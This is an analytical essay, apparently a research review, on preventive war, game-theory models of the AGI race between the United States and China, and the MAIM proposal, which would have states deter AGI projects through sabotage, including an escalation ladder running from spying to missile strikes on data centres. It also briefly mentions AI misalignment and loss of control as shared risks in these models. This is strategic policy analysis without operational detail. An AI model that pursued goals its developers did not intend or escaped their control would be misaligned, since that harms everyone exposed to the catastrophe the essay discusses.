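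So the decision fits the rational model, but how good it was depended on organisations that had misidentified the key site and on one planner who questioned the premise. Domestic politics also favoured restraint, because President Johnson was running for election as the peace candidate against the hawkish Barry Goldwater. Burr and Richelson say it is impossible to know whether this was decisive.

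### The Soviet Union and China in 1969

Five years later the Soviet Union faced a China armed with hydrogen bombs. Chinese troops killed 31 Soviet border guards on a disputed river island on 2 March 1969, and fighting continued for months. In August a Soviet diplomat in Washington asked an American official how the United States would react if the Soviet Union attacked China's nuclear installations.

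The evidence about Soviet intentions is much thinner than the American record. Arkady Shevchenko, a Soviet diplomat who later defected, wrote that the defence minister, Andrei Grechko, favoured a massive nuclear attack, and that General Nikolai Ogarkov warned it could lead to an endless war with a country too large to destroy. Burr and Richelson say only that Moscow threatened action and that its real intent is unclear. President Nixon decided that the United States could not let the Soviet Union crush China. In September the Soviet premier flew to Beijing to meet his Chinese counterpart, Zhou Enlai, and border talks began the next month.

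In 1969 China had no missile that could reach Moscow, so its ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack was far from secure. Soviet leaders either decided not to attack anyway or were bluffing from the start. If they were bluffing, the threat may have worked, since China agreed to negotiate, and Schelling's account of brinkmanship explains the episode better than any theory of preventive war.

### The Soviet leadership from 1985 to 1991

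When Mikhail Gorbachev took power in March 1985, the Soviet economy had almost stopped growing and the country was, by many Western estimates, spending at least 15 per cent of its output on defence. He told the ruling Politburo in 1986 that the country was at the limit of its capacity and would lose another round of the arms race. Over the next five years, Soviet leaders cut their forces, let the communist governments of Eastern Europe fall and accepted a united Germany inside NATO.

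In 1983 President Reagan announced research into a shield against nuclear missiles, which in theory could have given the United States a decisive advantage by protecting it from Soviet retaliation. Gorbachev fought the project hard at the Reykjavik summit of 1986. But his scientific advisers thought the Soviet Union could defeat such a shield with cheap countermeasures, and in 1987 he stopped demanding limits on the project in exchange for a treaty on medium-range missiles.

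Many officials hated the retreat. Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev left his post as chief of the general staff in December 1988, as Gorbachev announced that he would cut half a million troops. In August 1991 the heads of the KGB and the defence ministry joined a coup against Gorbachev that collapsed after three days. But even they wanted to use force at home, to hold the Soviet Union together, and no leading faction is known to have proposed attacking the West.

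The rational model explains that absence well. The Soviet Union had around 40,000 nuclear warheads in 1986, enough to make an invasion suicidal, so decline threatened its influence and its system of government more than its territory. West Germany also gave 12 billion marks and an interest-free loan towards the cost of withdrawing Soviet troops, which made the retreat easier to accept.

The model is less helpful in explaining how far and how fast the leadership retreated. Stephen Brooks and William Wohlforth argued in *Power, Globalization, and the End of the Cold War* (2000) that economic decline left little alternative to retreat. Other scholars give more weight to Gorbachev's own beliefs, and a different general secretary might have delayed the retreat for another decade. Gorbachev also expected reform to revive the country. He never weighed permanent decline against war, and by the time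 decline was unmistakable he had lost most of his power to stop it.

### Who attacks nuclear programmes?

Many leaders have faced the narrower decision of whether to bomb a rival's nuclear facilities. In *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, the political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann collected cases from 1942 to 2007, including the American and Soviet ones above.

| Target | Attacked | Considered but not attacked |
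|---|---|---|
| Without nuclear weapons | German-controlled plant in Norway, 1942–44; Iraq, 1980, 1981, 1991, 1993 and 1998; Iran, from 1984; Syria, 2007 | Israel, 1967; China, early 1960s; South Africa, 1970s; Pakistan, 1982–87; India, 1984; North Korea, 1991 and 1994 |
| With nuclear weapons | Israel, 1991 | Soviet Union, 1950s; China, 1969; Israel, 1981 |

The only attack on a nuclear-armed state's facilities came during the Gulf War, when Iraq fired missiles towards Israel's reactor at Dimona and missed widely. Most of the other attacks also took place during wars. Fuhrmann counts only two surprise attacks in peacetime, Israel's raids on single reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007.

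Some of the others came close to attacking. Indira Gandhi, India's prime minister, approved an attack on Pakistan's enrichment plant but called it off at the last minute. William Perry, the US defence secretary in 1994, later said his government had been prepared to risk war to stop North Korea's nuclear programme, but a diplomatic agreement ended that crisis.

Fuhrmann wrote *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (2010) with Sarah Kreps, who later contributed to the collection on the AGI race. Of the conditions they tested, three were associated with attacks and serious plans to attack between 1941 and 2000: a history of violent conflict between the two states, a highly autocratic target and divergent foreign policies. For violent conflict, the estimated effect was nearly three times its standard error (2.845 against 1.006). A later team got the same figures when it reran the analysis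 with the original data and code.

They also found that the prospect of military retaliation did not deter states. The targets in the study had no nuclear weapons and could threaten only conventional retaliation, so the finding may not hold for a race between nuclear powers. The dataset also includes attacks that governments considered and then dropped, so a leader who abandoned a planned strike for fear of retaliation would still count as evidence that states are interested in striking. Fuhrmann thinks the prospect of severe military consequences helped dissuade the United States from bombing China and North Korea.

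### The attacks on Iran in 2025 and 2026

Iran met all three conditions when Israel began bombing its nuclear sites, missile forces and commanders on 13 June 2025. Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, said Iran could have a nuclear weapon within months. The US director of national intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, had told Congress in March that American agencies did not believe Iran was building one. But the International Atomic Energy Agency estimated that Iran had more than 400 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, a short step from weapons grade.

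On 22 June the United States joined in and struck the nuclear sites at Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan. Iran gave warning before firing missiles at an American base in Qatar, and a ceasefire began on 24 June. President Trump said the strikes had "obliterated" the sites. The Defense Intelligence Agency estimated in a leaked early assessment that they had delayed Iran's nuclear program by a few months, while the Pentagon's spokesman later said up to two years. On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel went to war with Iran again.

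Fuhrmann had warned that a programme spread over many sites would be much harder to stop than Iraq's or Syria's. The disagreement about the delay suggests he was right, but the difficulty did not prevent the attack. A leader should probably be even less confident that one raid on data centres would end a rival's AGI project, since the developers could copy their models to other sites.

None of this shows how much nuclear risk a leader would accept. Suppose a conventional war with a non-nuclear rival counts as −5, and an attack would succeed with no chance of nuclear war. A leader who counts decline as −10, as in the worked case, should attack, and so should one who counts it as −70. Yet in a conflict with a nuclear power, their risk thresholds would be 10 and 70 per cent respectively, leaving aside the harm from conventional fighting. Israel and the United States knew that Iran could not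 answer with nuclear weapons, so their decision is compatible with either threshold.

### How declining great powers behave

In *Graceful Decline?*, MacDonald and Parent (2011) identified 18 cases since 1870 in which a great power fell at least one place in the ranking of the world's largest economies and stayed there for at least five years. They chose their cases by looking for decline, whereas studies of nuclear programmes start with states that had alarmed someone.

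International Security's *Resurrecting Retrenchment*, a summary by the same two political scientists, gives the results:

- The declining power retrenched in 11 to 15 of the 18 cases, which means that it cut military spending, shifted burdens to allies or gave up commitments.
- War broke out near the time of the change in rank in 1 to 4 cases, or 6 to 22 per cent.
- Six of the 15 states that retrenched later regained their rank, and none of the others did.
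- Declining powers were 26 per cent less likely than the average great power to start a dispute with another state.

States that declined faster retrenched more. This doesn't necessarily contradict Powell's argument that rapid shifts in power cause preventive wars, because the two concern different kinds of decline. A great power that slips from third to fourth in economic output over several years can still defend itself and bargain, whereas Powell's argument applies when a state's chance of winning a war collapses. A rival's AGI might cause such a collapse, or it might only lower the other state's economic rank.

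*Decline or Renewal?* (Philip Zelikow, 2019) reviews MacDonald and Parent's later book, which reduced the sample to 16 cases. Zelikow agrees with their general argument but criticises their use of economic rankings to measure decline. He points out that leaders react to what they believe about decline, and that the rankings miss some of the most important beliefs. The dataset leaves out Germany's fear of Russia in 1914 and the American debate about preventive war after 1949. Zelikow would rather study every time a great power seriously debated its own decline. He expects that a sample three times as large would still show many peaceful adjustments.

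Germany in 1914 also shows how one state's recovery can mean decline for another. Russia pulled back after its defeat by Japan in 1905, rebuilt its economy and in 1912 began a large military programme due to finish in 1917. German leaders thought they were running out of time. Zelikow is more cautious than Copeland about blaming the war on German decline. He thinks the chancellor was not planning a preventive war in early July 1914, though German fears of Russia's revival helped drive the crisis.

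### What the record leaves out

A decision not to attack is harder for historians to find than a war, because the evidence may be a memo that stays classified for decades. It was 1988 before the public learned from documents that Kennedy had considered force against China. Bundy dismissed this at the time as "talk, not serious planning or real intent", but later releases showed that he had been one of the main people pursuing it. Leaders who rejected an attack without asking for a plan would leave even less evidence. Historians therefore probably undercount restraint, which makes attacks look like a more common response to decline than they are.

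There are also few cases of leaders holding back from attacking a nuclear power. Great powers seriously considered a preventive attack on a nuclear-armed rival in perhaps two of the episodes above, the American debate after 1949 and the Soviet one in 1969. Two cases are too few to show that such attacks will not happen.

No past leader faced a rival about to gain AGI. The closest comparisons are the early atomic monopoly and Reagan's missile shield, and both gave less power over a major rival than some people had expected. Leaders had time to find that out, but they might not if AI progress were fast enough.

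Most of the cases also fit more than one model. Kennedy's concern about China could reflect a rational fear of nuclear proliferation, an aversion to losing American dominance in Asia, or worry about how voters would react to a Chinese bomb. The most useful evidence comes from officials who had the same information and still disagreed. In November 1963 Robert Komer of the National Security Council staff told his boss, Bundy, that if Robert Johnson was right about China's caution, the United States had less reason to attack. Bundy remained interested in attacking. He and Komer had access to much the same intelligence about Baotou and Lanzhou, but they disagreed about how bad it would be to live with a nuclear China.

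## What do game-theory models of the AGI race assume about leaders?

Most formal models of the AGI race are about how fast to build AGI or when to deploy it, and few include the option to attack. They are still relevant because they offer explanations of why two governments that both fear the outcome might keep racing until one has to choose between decline and war.

### Fast or careful?

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), models two identical countries. Each chooses between a baseline pace and an accelerated pace that puts less effort into reducing risk, without knowing what the other has chosen. The country that develops AGI first receives a payoff of A, and the other, which adopts the technology later, receives B. If either accelerates, both lose c, which covers misuse, loss of control over AGI and conflict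 between great powers. War enters the model only as part of c, so neither country's leader decides whether to start one.

Countries that choose the same pace have equal chances of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to x, which is below half. Accelerating alone therefore raises a country's expected prize by:

(0.5 − x)(A − B)

If A is 100, B is 20 and x is 0.25, this gain is 20. These values are invented, and they lead to different games depending on c:

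| Own pace | Rival's pace | Payoff if c = 10 | Payoff if c = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Baseline | 60 | 60 |
| Accelerated | Baseline | 70 | 50 |
| Baseline | Accelerated | 30 | 10 |
| Accelerated | Accelerated | 50 | 30 |

When c is 10, each country does better by accelerating, whatever its rival does, so both accelerate and each gets 50 instead of the 60 it would get if both held back. This is a prisoner's dilemma. When c is 30, each country does best by matching its rival, so the game becomes a coordination game in which mutual restraint and mutual acceleration are both stable.

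A country that knows its rival is accelerating faces the shared danger c whatever it does, so accelerating is better even if c is 1,000. A country that is unsure should hold back if it puts the chance of its rival holding back above 20/c. That threshold is two in three when c is 30 and one in ten when c is 200, so a greater shared danger reduces the trust that restraint requires.

Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that they assume a second accelerating country adds nothing to the danger. If it added more than 20 in this example, a country would hold back even if it knew its rival was racing. They also note that the country in second place might gain more by copying, and that China may care more about spreading AI through its economy than about being first.

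In another version, the countries choose again in each round until AGI arrives. Restraint can last if each country would respond to any acceleration by accelerating permanently. Suppose c is 10 and ordinary AI progress yields the same benefit at either pace. Restraint is worth 60. A country that accelerates gets 70 if AGI arrives in that round and 50 if it doesn't, because its rival then accelerates too. Restraint is the better choice as long as the chance of AGI arriving in the current round is below 50 per cent. An agreement to go slowly would be weakest when leaders thought AGI was very close, which is also when they would be most likely to discuss an attack.

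### Sabotage as the normal state of affairs

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models hostile moves between the United States and China. In the model, both economies grow fastest if the two countries cooperate, but the dominant equilibrium is for each to sabotage the other. Root then adds repeated play, pre-emptive strikes and "wonder weapons" produced by AGI breakthroughs, and finds that each makes competition and instability worse. Conditions for cooperation appear only when Root includes risks that accumulate over time, such as misuse, proliferation and misalignment (AI pursuing goals its developers did not intend).

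Some invented payoffs, which are not Root's, show how this can work. Each country gets 10 if neither sabotages the other and 5 if both do. If only one does, it gets 12 and the other gets 2. A country therefore gets 2 more by sabotaging than by not sabotaging if its rival doesn't sabotage, and 3 more if its rival does.

Repeating the game often makes cooperation easier, as it can in the model by Abraham and colleagues. With these payoffs, the threat of permanent retaliation would prevent sabotage if the chance of another round was above about 29 per cent. But if sabotaging a peaceful rival could secure a wonder weapon worth 40, the chance would have to be above 86 per cent. A pre-emptive strike that left the victim unable to retaliate would remove that threat.

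All this depends on sabotage having little downside for the country that carries it out. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* questions whether either country could do enough damage without nuclear weapons. If nuclear war counts as −100 and sabotaging adds 3 percentage points to its probability, sabotage is no longer worthwhile in this example. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, warn that AI projects may become so resistant to covert sabotage that states could threaten them only with ballistic attacks. A leader willing to sabotage would then have to decide whether to fire missiles, and a model that assumes sabotage has little downside doesn't help much with that decision.

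### When the size of the disaster stops mattering

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, models a later stage of the race, when two states are close to AGI and each must decide whether to deploy it first. AGI is safe with probability π, in which case it is worth V. If it is unsafe, each state loses D in the resulting disaster. The first state to deploy pays an investment cost I, and the other receives a share S of the value.

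deploying first = (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

waiting = SπV − (1 − π)D

The disaster term is the same in both lines, so it cancels when a state compares them. The state deploys if:

V > I ÷ ((1 − 2S)π)

Tan assumes that the winner takes nearly everything, so S is close to 0. Suppose S is 0, I is 8, π is 0.8, V is 20 and D is 100. Deploying is then worth −12 and waiting −20, so the state deploys even though it expects to be worse off than if AGI did not exist. Making the disaster ten times as bad, by raising D to 1,000, lowers the value of deploying to −192 and of waiting to −200, so the state still deploys.

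A state with no rival would deploy only if V was above 35 when D is 100, or above 260 when D is 1,000. A state with a rival deploys whenever V is above 10. Tan calls the range between these thresholds the "suicide region". It grows as the disaster gets worse, because only the threshold for a state with no rival rises.

Tan contrasts this with a nuclear first strike. A state that does not strike keeps the status quo, which is worth 0, so D counts only against striking. If π is now the chance of destroying the rival's forces before they can retaliate, the threshold is:

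V > (I + (1 − π)D) ÷ π

With the same numbers, the threshold is again 35 or 260. The forum post *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* similarly separates building nuclear weapons from using them. Building them is a prisoner's dilemma. But if both sides have secure second strikes, both prefer that nobody uses them, and each only needs assurance that the other will hold back.

Tan's two cases differ mainly in what the rival will do. If one state holds back from deploying AGI, Tan assumes that the other will deploy it. If one state holds back from a nuclear strike, Tan assumes that nobody strikes. Both cases fit a single formula in which q is the probability that the rival would also hold back, S is 0 and mutual restraint is worth 0:

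V > (I + q(1 − π)D) ÷ π

Setting q to 0 gives the AGI result, and setting it to 1 gives the nuclear one. If q is 0.5, meaning there is an even chance that the rival would hold back, the threshold for deploying AGI is 22.5 when the size of the disaster, D, is 100, and 135 when D is 1,000. The size of the disaster is therefore irrelevant only to a leader who is certain that the rival will deploy. A leader certain that a nuclear attack was coming anyway could reason in much the same way, which is why pre-emptive attacks can look rational.

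Tan defends the assumption by saying that the race has already begun, so rivals are accelerating by default and their acceleration is not something to deter. That may be true of research and investment. But a rival that is building AGI quickly might still hesitate to deploy a system if it saw a one-in-five chance of its own ruin.

The results also depend on the assumption that the loser gets nothing. Fearon, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, expects mutual nuclear vulnerability to survive AGI, whereas Tan assumes that the loser would have no second strike. If the loser kept 30 per cent of AGI's value, the threshold for deploying would rise from 10 to 25, and if it kept about 42 per cent, the suicide region would disappear. Submarines would protect a country's independence but not its share of the profits, though a loser that could still retaliate would be better able to bargain for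 a share.

### Changing the leader

All three models treat each state as a single decision-maker, and none includes a leader who could lose office. The payoffs are final positions, and the usual method weighs each by its true probability. Abraham and colleagues also assume that both countries have the same complete information about the payoffs and risks, and that governments direct their AI companies.

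The next table shows how the result in Tan's model changes for different kinds of leader. D is 100 unless stated otherwise, and the rival is certain to deploy if the leader waits.

| Change to the leader or the case | Deploys if AGI is worth more than |
|---|---|
| No change | 10 |
| The disaster is ten times as bad | 10 |
| The leader is loss-averse and has accepted second place | 12.5 |
| The leader thinks the rival's AGI is 5 percentage points less likely to be safe | 3.75 |
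| The leader thinks the rival's AGI is 5 percentage points more likely to be safe | 16.25 |
| The leader personally loses 5 if the rival deploys safe AGI | 5 |
| The leader personally loses 50 for causing a disaster | 22.5 |

In Tan's model, the disaster still cancels out when the leader is loss-averse, because the leader faces the same disaster either way. Loss aversion raises the threshold only because the leader dislikes losing the investment. The figure of 12.5 uses the 1992 loss-aversion coefficient of 2.25 and leaves out the rest of prospect theory.

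The equivalent result in the model by Abraham and colleagues also holds. If the rival is accelerating, doing the same improves a state's chance of coming first with no added downside, so it is the better choice whatever the leader's reference point. Reference points matter more when the rival is holding back. A rational state then accelerates if c is below 20. With the same coefficient, a leader who has accepted second place accelerates only if c is below about 15, while one who expects 60, the average result of a careful race, does so if c is below about 25.

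Tan's cancellation fails when beliefs about safety are unequal. Tan shows that a leader who trusts the country's own developers more than the rival's has an additional reason to deploy first, and that this reason grows stronger with the size of the disaster. The people most worried about a catastrophe may therefore be the most eager to race. Tan finds the same reasoning among the heads of AI companies, who have justified racing by saying that less careful competitors would otherwise win.

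The same equation can also imply that a leader should wait. If D is 1,000 and V is 20, this happens when the leader thinks the rival's AGI is just one percentage point more likely to be safe than their own. When the disaster is this large, a tiny difference in trust can determine the choice. Two governments are unlikely to have exactly the same confidence in each other's engineers, so Tan's main result describes an unusual case.

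Tan also argues that a limited AI disaster, or "warning shot", would probably not slow the race, because it would only make leaders think a full disaster would be worse than they had thought. But a warning shot might also make them doubt that their own AGI was safe. If their confidence in its safety fell from 80 to 40 per cent, the threshold in the original case would double to 20.

A leader's private stakes can move the threshold either way, as the last two rows of the table show. Tan proposes creating such a stake by requiring whoever deploys AGI to put up a deposit, which they would forfeit if they deployed without an independent safety certificate. The deposit would have to be twice one state's loss from the disaster to correct the incentive fully, and Tan concedes that nobody could pay that if the disaster were global ruin. A smaller deposit would still raise the threshold.

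A leader's age could also affect the choice. *Motivations and incentives around AGI* (Mironov, 2026) compares getting AGI in 3 years, at a 20 per cent risk of killing everyone, to getting it in 15 years, at a 5 per cent risk. In either case, if everyone survives, there is a 20 per cent chance that AGI cures all illness, including ageing. A 30-year-old who cared only about their own life would wait, but a 75-year-old might not. If the older person had a 40 per cent chance of living another 15 years, their chance of benefiting from a cure would be 16 per cent with early AGI and about 8 per cent with late AGI. Xi is 73 and Trump is 80. Both presumably care about more than their own lifespans, but the game-theory models cannot represent a leader who doesn't.

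Organisations affect these results mainly through what they tell leaders about the rival. In Tan's model, a leader who knew there was an even chance that the rival would hold back would deploy AGI only if its value passed a threshold of 22.5, so they would not deploy AGI worth 20. If an intelligence agency wrongly reported that the rival was certain to deploy, the threshold would fall to 10 and the leader would deploy.

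Repeated play is vulnerable to false alarms, because restraint depends on each country punishing the other for accelerating. If each round carried a 5 per cent chance that one country would wrongly conclude that the other had accelerated, the chance of at least one such mistake in ten rounds would be about 40 per cent. Under the strategy described earlier, a single mistake would end restraint permanently. A company that accelerated against its government's wishes could have the same effect. Abraham and colleagues stress the need to verify what a rival is doing, but either inspectors would have to be right nearly all the time or the punishment would have to be milder.

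### Incentives or forecasts?

Other modellers also assume that states are rational but reach more hopeful conclusions. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that can each pause or race to superintelligence, where racing carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe. A state can reduce the danger by pausing even if its rival does not, so pausing is rational for both if they think the catastrophe would be bad enough. If they think it would be somewhat less severe, a state with a large lead may pause while the one behind races. Two evenly matched states are the most likely to race. Roussel and colleagues think the conditions for a pause are limited now but becoming more favourable, because experts and the public increasingly see uncontrolled AI as dangerous.

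Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, go further and argue that mutual restraint is the rational choice for both the United States and China. Whether rational leaders will race therefore depends on how much the loser keeps, whether one state's caution makes both safer, and what each expects the other to do.

Modellers can reasonably defend treating leaders as simpler than they are. Abraham and colleagues say they use a "stylized model" to explore the incentives behind countries' behaviour and to find ways of changing them. Roussel and colleagues point out that game theory identifies which combinations of choices are stable but does not predict which strategy the other player will choose. A model with four or five variables also makes it easy to find the assumption responsible for a result, such as the assumption that the rival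 is certain to deploy. Including the leader's age, career and intelligence service from the start would make this much harder.

The defence is weaker when a modeller uses the result to describe or predict events. Tan says the race's acceleration in 2024 and 2025, while researchers were warning of disaster, is consistent with the suicide region. But it is also consistent with leaders who didn't believe the warnings, or who gave little thought to AGI and wanted the economic benefits of ordinary AI.

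A Lowy Institute article gives a version of Tan's argument in which states race because they regard guaranteed defeat and the loss of sovereignty as worse than a high risk of catastrophe. Tan's equations lead to a race without this assumption. In Tan's example, a state still races even though coming second to a safe AGI has a payoff of 0, far better than the −100 for a disaster. The equations don't show whether Xi or Trump would actually prefer a high risk of ruin to second place.

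## What do proposals to deter or attack AGI projects assume?

Most game-theory models of the AGI race leave out attacks, but several strategists have built policy proposals around them. Some want governments to threaten sabotage to deter anyone from racing. Others want the United States to prepare for strikes in case China gets ahead, or to make its own AI industry hard to attack.

The best-known proposal is mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), which Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) introduced in *Superintelligence Strategy*. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the AI data company Scale AI. They expect rivals to sabotage any state that makes an aggressive bid for AI dominance, and think the threat of sabotage could keep states from trying.

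### From espionage to missiles

In their account, a state that falls far behind has two things to fear. A rival that controls a superintelligence could dominate everyone else, and a rival that loses control of one could endanger everyone. The trailing state will therefore act before the rival finishes. Its options form what strategists call an escalation ladder:

1. Spies find out what the rival is building and where.
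2. Insiders or hackers secretly degrade the training of the rival's AI.
3. Open cyberattacks disrupt data centres or the power plants that supply them.
4. Missiles or other weapons destroy data centres.
5. The conflict widens to targets that have nothing to do with AI.

A government that expects rivals to disrupt its AI project has little to gain from racing to build superintelligence and some reason to accept inspections instead. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, argue that AI projects are easy to disrupt because the most advanced ones need data centres too large and hot to bury easily, security at most AI companies is lax, and the supply chains for the best chips are fragile.

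MAIM's name echoes mutual assured destruction, in which each side can retaliate after a nuclear attack. But under MAIM, a country attacks first, to try to stop a rival's project. Hendrycks and Khoja compare this to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. Iran has no nuclear weapons, though, so the comparison is of little use in judging the risk of attacking a country that has them.

Hendrycks and colleagues say they are not advocating attacks. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, found it unclear whether they were predicting how states will behave or recommending it. A reply beneath that essay answers that they were doing both: AI projects are vulnerable now, and states should keep them that way. Delaney, in *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, a later review of the debate, treats the argument as a forecast. (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence.)

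### Why would one leader attack and the other give way?

MAIM works only if the trailing state would rather risk war than decline, and the leading state would give up its lead to avoid that risk. Wildeford and Delaney treat these as separate premises, with China as the trailing state and the United States as the leading one.

The wording of *Superintelligence Strategy* mostly fits the rational unitary-state model. Its decision-makers are "states", which "will not sit by quietly" while a rival races for a monopoly. In the paper, falling behind threatens a state's survival, so decline is closer to the −70 of the worked case than to the −10. Leaders' careers play no part in the analysis. Hendrycks and colleagues list "Preserve Rational Decision-Making" as one condition for a stable regime, and under that heading they ask governments to explain the steps of the escalation ladder to one another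 so that nobody misreads a limited attack.

These proposals assume less caution from leaders. They warn that officials who think in terms of the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" could accept a serious risk of losing control of AI rather than fall behind. Such officials would carry out a threat to sabotage a rival's project, but they would also be hard to deter by threatening their own.

Powell's formula for a state's resolve, the highest risk of nuclear attack it would accept to prevail, gives a condition under which both premises can hold. Suppose both states value today's position at 0 and nuclear war at −100. If the United States values dominance at 20 and stopping would leave it where it is now, its resolve is 20/120, or about 17 per cent. If China values American dominance at −70, its resolve is 70 per cent and Washington should give way, but at −10 its resolve is only 10 per cent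 and Beijing should give way. With these numbers, MAIM restrains a rational United States only if China thinks decline is more than a sixth as bad as nuclear war and Washington knows this.

Hendrycks and Khoja think a trailing state would have good reason to be that afraid. They say Russia would not be reassured by an American promise to use superintelligence only for peaceful purposes, which is a simple case of the commitment problem. Wildeford and Delaney are less convinced that the leader would gain so much, because China was only about six months behind when they wrote, it might steal the finished model, and states could probably harden their nuclear forces enough to keep a second-strike capability.

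Hendrycks and Khoja respond that a lead of a few months might turn into an enormous difference in capability once AI can improve itself without human help. They call this fully autonomous research an "intelligence recursion". According to the reply beneath Wildeford and Delaney's essay, stealing the model could itself count as a maiming attack, since it narrows the gap. But if theft were enough, China would have much less reason to risk anything more violent.

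### Is stopping a forgone gain or a loss?

*Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* is an early critique by three RAND researchers, Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr. One of its objections, which Hendrycks and Khoja quote, is that halting a project is about as bad for a state as having a rival wreck it, because the state loses the project either way. Its leader might as well continue, in case the sabotage fails.

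Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a state whose bid failed would lose more than the project. It would have to spend heavily on protecting its data centres, and its rivals would respond with increasingly severe measures. David Abecassis works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that wants governments to halt work on superintelligence. In *Refining MAIM* (2025), he distinguishes deterrence by denial, which makes an action likely to fail, from deterrence by punishment, which adds a further penalty. He thinks sabotage would probably only delay an AI project, so MAIM would need punishment as well, which is more likely to escalate.

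The amount of punishment needed for deterrence depends on the leader. Suppose again that dominance is worth 20 more than today's position and stopping is worth 0. The table gives the lowest chance of success at which a leader would keep racing. The prospect-theory figures use the 1992 formulas.

| Extra cost of a failed bid | Rational leader | Prospect theory: stopping is a forgone gain | Prospect theory: stopping is a loss |
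|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Any chance | Any chance | Any chance |
| 5 | 20% | 37% | 7% |
| 20 | 50% | 79% | 36% |

A leader who measures outcomes from today's position sees stopping as a forgone gain, while one who already regards dominance as the country's due sees it as a loss. If a failed bid adds a loss of 5, the first leader stops unless the project has a better than one-in-three chance of success, but the second continues even when the chance is about one in fifteen. Even a punishment as large as the prize would not stop the second leader if the project had a 40 per cent chance of success.

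American leaders may already be closer to the second type. Mazarr writes in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that American officials and AI executives assume they are ahead and can stay ahead. If people adjust their expectations quickly after gains, as Levy argued, giving up the lead will soon become painful for any state that takes it. A warning would therefore work better before a breakthrough than after one.

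Abecassis suggests that a cautious government might hold back from an uncertain project, even if the expected gain was large, because it would dread losing a huge investment or starting a war. That possibility favours MAIM, but he also thinks fear or ambition could lead the same government to take risks it normally wouldn't.

### Can agencies recognise the trigger?

Abecassis tests MAIM against seven conditions for successful deterrence. A state must be unable to do the forbidden thing without crossing a red line. Its rival must be able to monitor that line and explain it clearly. The rival must be able and willing to carry out its threat. The threat must outweigh what the state would gain, and the state must base its decisions on what it could gain or lose. He considers the red line MAIM's biggest weakness.

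In a post on X, Hendrycks gave an intelligence recursion as an example of a red line. Abecassis objects that this red line leaves almost no time to respond if the recursion is fast. AI already speeds up AI research and will do so more with each new system, so a state could also approach the line in small steps, none of which seems to justify an attack. Developers often can't predict what a new model will be able to do, and a foreign intelligence service would know even less. Developers can also extend a model's abilities after training.

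Inspections are the obvious remedy, and Hendrycks and colleagues say that the threat of sabotage gives states the leverage to demand them. Abecassis finds this circular, since a state would need inspections to know when to carry out the threat it was using to obtain them. The state could avoid this problem by threatening unrelated targets, but he thinks this would amount to blackmail and that other states would resist it.

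In their reply, Hendrycks and Khoja say that in most projections a recursion takes months or years to produce superintelligence, which is long enough to intervene. They also say a red line doesn't have to be precise. Nobody has taken down the American power grid with a cyberattack, although the United States has never said exactly how much damage would bring a nuclear response. But they accept that a line as vague as "AGI" would not work.

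A vague warning may be enough to deter an attack on a power grid, because a government knows whether it is carrying one out. But a government with a large AI industry may not know whether its own companies' research has become autonomous enough to alarm a rival.

The rival may not know either. Jason Ross Arnold argues in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that following another country's progress is harder than the proposal admits. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that a recursion has begun. An intelligence agency would notice 80 per cent of real ones, but would also raise the alarm in 10 per cent of cases where nothing had happened. When the alarm comes, the chance that it is right is:

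0.08 ÷ (0.08 + 0.09) ≈ 47%

If decline counts as −10, a rational leader who understood this would have a risk threshold of about 4.7 per cent, compared with 10 per cent for a leader who took the alarm as fact. Agencies like this would also weaken deterrence, because a country that obeyed the rules would still have a 10 per cent chance of setting off an alarm.

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr feared that each side would watch the other "with an intensity verging on paranoia", resulting in a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Hendrycks and Khoja agree with much of this but blame the race itself. They write that escalation is unavoidable "if states are rational" and do not cooperate. They think MAIM would make a dangerous situation more orderly by giving governments rules and channels for discussing it.

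That defence is fair to the extent that leaders would consider sabotage anyway, but a doctrine can also lead governments to plan and budget for it. Wildeford and Delaney point out that governments now see AI training as normal business and missile strikes on data centres as unacceptable. MAIM would have to change that attitude. If acceptance of strikes spread faster than reliable inspection, governments would be more willing to attack but no better at judging when to do so.

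Hendrycks and Khoja add that if all other communication fails, a state can use an early attack to tell its rival that the rival has crossed a line. This assumes the rival understands the message. Engineers might mistake secret sabotage for an ordinary fault, and a government might mistake an open cyberattack for the start of something larger.

### Would the trailing state carry out the threat?

According to Wildeford and Delaney, nuclear deterrence works because a launch is unmistakable, the victim can see it coming and knows who fired, and the victim could almost certainly still retaliate successfully. Nuclear weapons also don't launch themselves, and both sides know all this. Wildeford and Delaney think none of these conditions can be assumed with AI. Hendrycks and Khoja call the comparison misplaced, because MAIM doesn't depend on retaliation, or even on the victim knowing who was responsible.

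Wildeford and Delaney also object that the victim can deter the sabotage, and this objection is harder to answer. In 2018 the first Trump administration said in its nuclear policy review that the United States might respond to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. Chinese leaders might prefer risking American domination to risking nuclear war. Hendrycks and Khoja cite the same kind of American threat as evidence that an imprecise red line can work. If the American red line does work, it protects American data centres from some of the attacks that MAIM relies on.

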